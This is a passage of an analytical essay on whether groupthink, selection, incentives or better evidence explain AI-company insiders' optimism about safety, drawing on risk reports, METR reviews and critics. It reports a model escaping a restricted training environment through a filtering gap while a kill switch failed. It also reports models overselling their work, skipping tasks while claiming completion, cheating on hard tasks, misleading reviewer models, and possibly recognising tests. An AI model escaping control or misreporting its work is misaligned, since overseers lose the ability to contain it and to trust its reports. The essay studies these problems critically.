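In the same reply, Amodei accepts that some of the critic's examples were mistakes, and says that something would be wrong if a company like his did not face harsh criticism almost every day. Hearing that from their leader would have encouraged Kennedy's advisers, but answering a critic in public is easier than inviting doubts from subordinates just before a decision. The reply doesn't show how Amodei runs meetings.

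At OpenAI, Pachocki has publicly opposed racing, and the company's policy proposals cite his call for "extreme caution". A leader who says this in public could still press for a particular release in private, so the table lists OpenAI as unknown.

Anthropic has methodical procedures for judging risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low, and the company published two reviews alongside it. METR wrote one. Evan Hubinger, whose doubts about alignment were well known to his colleagues, wrote the other with Daniel Ziegler. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the one Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, divides its case into numbered claims and lists several ways it could be wrong.

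A procedure can be methodical and still be inadequate. Jurkovic and colleagues called the 2026 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Procedures also fail when people don't follow them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a case from the same report in which unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

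The best evidence about OpenAI's procedures comes from an accident on September 20, 2026, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet and escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use or release.

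The failed kill switch supports Janis's idea that groups neglect to ask what could go wrong, though haste could explain it equally well. The pause is evidence against groupthink, which should make a company explain away a warning. OpenAI instead halted its most valuable work for eleven days. The pause followed the second escape the company had disclosed in about two months. If OpenAI had been normalising deviance, as Vaughan thought NASA had done, we might expect it to have treated the second escape more lightly than the first. But an escaped model is much harder to ignore than a colleague's doubts, so we can't infer from the pause how OpenAI treats warnings that come before an accident.

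Both companies are under a lot of stress. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after a wave of incidents with misaligned models, and that several researchers and leaders in the industry now consider the danger urgent. Staff who think a less careful rival will build superintelligence if they don't may also see little hope of a better plan than their leader's, which is one of Janis's stressful conditions.

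Together, the antecedents don't make a strong case for groupthink at any of the three companies. The conditions with the most support are stress and Amodei's influence over strategy. Experiments and case studies show that leadership has an effect, but they give little reason to think that stress leads to groupthink.

### Six explanations compared

The next table lists explanations for why some group of insiders might be more optimistic than its critics, and what else we should find if each explanation is correct.

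| Explanation | Private and public belief | Newcomers | Long-serving staff | Leavers | Outsiders shown the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Match, because members have suppressed their doubts | Lose their doubts as they grow close to a team | Most optimistic in the closest teams | Recover some doubts once away from the group | Less optimistic than insiders |
| Unshared information | Match | Bring new facts but seldom mention them | Differ from team to team, depending on what each has seen | Change their minds if they learn what other teams knew | Less optimistic, if they see what every team knows |
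| Identity | Mostly match, though members may defend the company to outsiders | Grow more optimistic as they come to see themselves as members | Slow to see a problem, but willing to raise it for the company's sake | See faults more readily as the attachment fades | Less optimistic, especially about the company's own conduct |
| Selection | Match | Arrive optimistic | Hold the views they arrived with | Were more doubtful from the start | Agree only if they already thought alike |
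| Incentives or silence | Match if money has changed what people believe; differ if doubters keep quiet | Grow optimistic as their shares gain value, or learn what not to say | Those with most to lose express the least doubt | Speak more freely once they have nothing to lose | Less optimistic, if they have no stake |
| Sound judgement from better evidence | Match | Change their minds soon after seeing internal results | Grow more or less optimistic as results improve or worsen | Keep their opinion | Come to agree with insiders |

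Most of the testimony fits selection and silence. Gao describes worried people who don't apply or don't stay, and insiders' accounts of confidentiality and money show why some who stay say little in public. But nobody has recorded what staff believed before they joined, so we can't tell how much hiring explains any company's outlook.

People at several competing AI companies apparently think that their own would use power over AI more responsibly than whichever company would replace it. They can't all be right, so some of them must be overrating their employer. This could be because they identify with the company, or because of selection, since people who care about safety tend to join the company they trust most. Tracking new employees' trust in the company should help distinguish these explanations. If it rises steadily after they are hired, identity or incentives are more likely to be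 responsible, and if it is high from the first day, selection is more likely.

Hubinger's public warnings fit the identity account in another way. He resembles the committed dissenters in Packer's studies because he has objected openly while staying at Anthropic. Groupthink theory predicts that people would keep such objections to themselves, at least on his team.

### Are current models as aligned as insiders think?

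The dispute that comes closest to testing these explanations is about models that people already use. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that many people, especially employees of AI companies, wrongly believe that current systems try to do what they are supposed to do. In his experience, the systems oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, and on very difficult tasks they often cheat without making that clear. He says a human colleague who behaved like this would seem pathologically dishonest.

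Most of Greenblatt's experience was with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but the first copy's misleading description sometimes convinced the reviewer. Greenblatt suspects that training rewards the models for seeming to succeed on tasks that are hard to check, and he doesn't think they have a hidden plan.

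He found Anthropic's published descriptions of these models much more favourable than his own experience, and gives three possible reasons. He uses the models differently from most people, leaving them to work alone for long periods on problems where success is hard to check. Anthropic may also have relied too heavily on its own measurements and on how the models behave for its own staff. He thinks these two reasons don't explain the whole gap, and that commercial incentives or other biases might account for the rest.

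Only the last of these reasons involves a motive to be optimistic. The other two are closer to unshared information, since staff who mostly use a model for ordinary programming will see it at its best and can honestly report that it behaves well. Greenblatt also thanks several Anthropic researchers, including Jan Leike and Samuel Marks, for comments on his essay or discussions of the topic, and people who shield their colleagues from unwelcome information don't usually help a critic improve his argument.

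Greenblatt's case is also limited, because it relies on his own impressions and what others told him, and because he chose the kind of work in which these faults are most common. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the exact problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He was less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to check, which includes much of alignment research. Leike hopes to hand that research to AI systems, so such faults would matter more to his plan than to most commercial uses.

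Anthropic's own case is about catastrophe rather than sloppy work. In its 2026 risk report, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the details of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. Someone could accept this whole argument and still agree with Greenblatt that the models oversell their work.

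METR's reviews come closest to showing outsiders the evidence that insiders see. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

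A second review, with much more access, covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

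These results suggest that people inside the companies do not share a large delusion about present danger, since informed outsiders reached the same overall conclusion. They are less reassuring about alignment, because the reviewers relied on the limits of the models' abilities, and those limits will not last. METR's review does not support concluding from today's low risk that alignment is going well.

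METR's agreement is also more reassuring the more independent its reviewers are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start out thinking Anthropic's assessment is equally likely to be sound or badly mistaken. If reviewers would agree with a sound assessment 90% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time, their agreement should raise our confidence that the assessment is sound to 90%. If they share enough of the company's assumptions to agree with a mistaken assessment 40% of the time, their agreement should raise our confidence to only about 69%. Many evaluators come from the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied, and Beth Barnes, who wrote the October review with two others, used to work at OpenAI. The reviewers' criticisms show that they don't simply defer to the company, but they may share some of its assumptions without noticing.

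Outside checks seem to be rare in alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its central result. However, nine of the ten seriously discussed their limitations, which researchers who feel invulnerable should be less ready to do. The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding.

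Better evidence may therefore justify some of the insiders' confidence, but outsiders have little way to tell when it does. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. If so, the same scores could mislead both staff and outside reviewers, even without pressure on either group to agree.

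### What each diagnosis would require

Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If leaders' opinions narrow discussion, leaders can wait to give their opinions until others have spoken, as Janis advised. This would achieve little at a company whose doubters never applied, because everyone would speak freely and still agree. Such a company would have to recruit people who disagree with it, or give outsiders some power over its decisions.

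Unshared information is easier to deal with. Staff who trust current models could spend a week giving them the kind of task on which Greenblatt finds them unreliable, and write down the results before discussing them. If identity is the problem, managers could give credit to people who find flaws in the company's plans, so that loyal employees have a reason to look for flaws.

If staff are hiding their doubts, the company needs anonymous reporting and contracts that let people talk after they leave. Neither would help if money has changed what staff believe, because they would have no doubts to report. The company would then have to make their pay depend less on the next release, or leave the release decision to people who own no shares. If insiders are optimistic because they know more, the company should show outsiders what it knows. Training staff to distrust their judgement would, in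 that case, make their decisions worse.

A company could try the wrong remedy for years without noticing. Suppose its problem is that worried employees keep leaving, but it appoints a devil's advocate. Its meetings and records would contain more debate, while the share of employees who believed the objections would keep falling.

### Reckless companies with worried staff

All these remedies aim to change what people believe or say, but a company may take great risks even if its staff judge them accurately. For example, a developer might have to choose between releasing a model now, with a 2% chance of destroying civilisation, and waiting, with a 10% chance of going bankrupt. A shareholder who cares only about money would lose the whole investment in either disaster, so releasing looks safer, with a 98% chance of keeping it compared with 90% for waiting. Even if every employee would prefer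 to wait, one who refuses to work on the release may just be replaced, and may expect a rival to release a similar model anyway.

Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) makes a related charge in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he doesn't know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has a greater duty to try to change those circumstances, and that Anthropic's behaviour doesn't match the danger its leaders describe. This accusation of inconsistency would be much weaker if Anthropic's leaders were sure that alignment would succeed.

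CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead over competitors to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Employees could support this plan as long as they trusted the company to stop in time. Their optimism would then be about the company's lead and self-control, so a survey about alignment would not measure it.

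Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up money for safety. His examples include supporting a California AI safety law when that was politically risky, and putting strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin, his critic, had listed $500 billion in deals for computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Both lists can be accurate. A company may make real sacrifices for safety and still take more risk than it should, because the size of those sacrifices does not measure the danger that remains.

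An alignment researcher at a frontier company has described how this can happen without anyone pretending. Colleagues who build more capable models hate it when a safety review delays a release, but they mind much less if safety researchers use 5% of the company's computing power. The researcher saw this as a good trade, since 5% is enough for a great deal of useful work. A critic answered that safety teams that never delay anything mainly protect the company's reputation. With this trade, a company could employ hundreds of sincere, worried and well-funded safety researchers and still release its models exactly when it would have without them.

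Better meetings would not change that, and one company acting alone might only lose its place to a rival. OpenAI recognises this difficulty in its policy proposals, which call for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".
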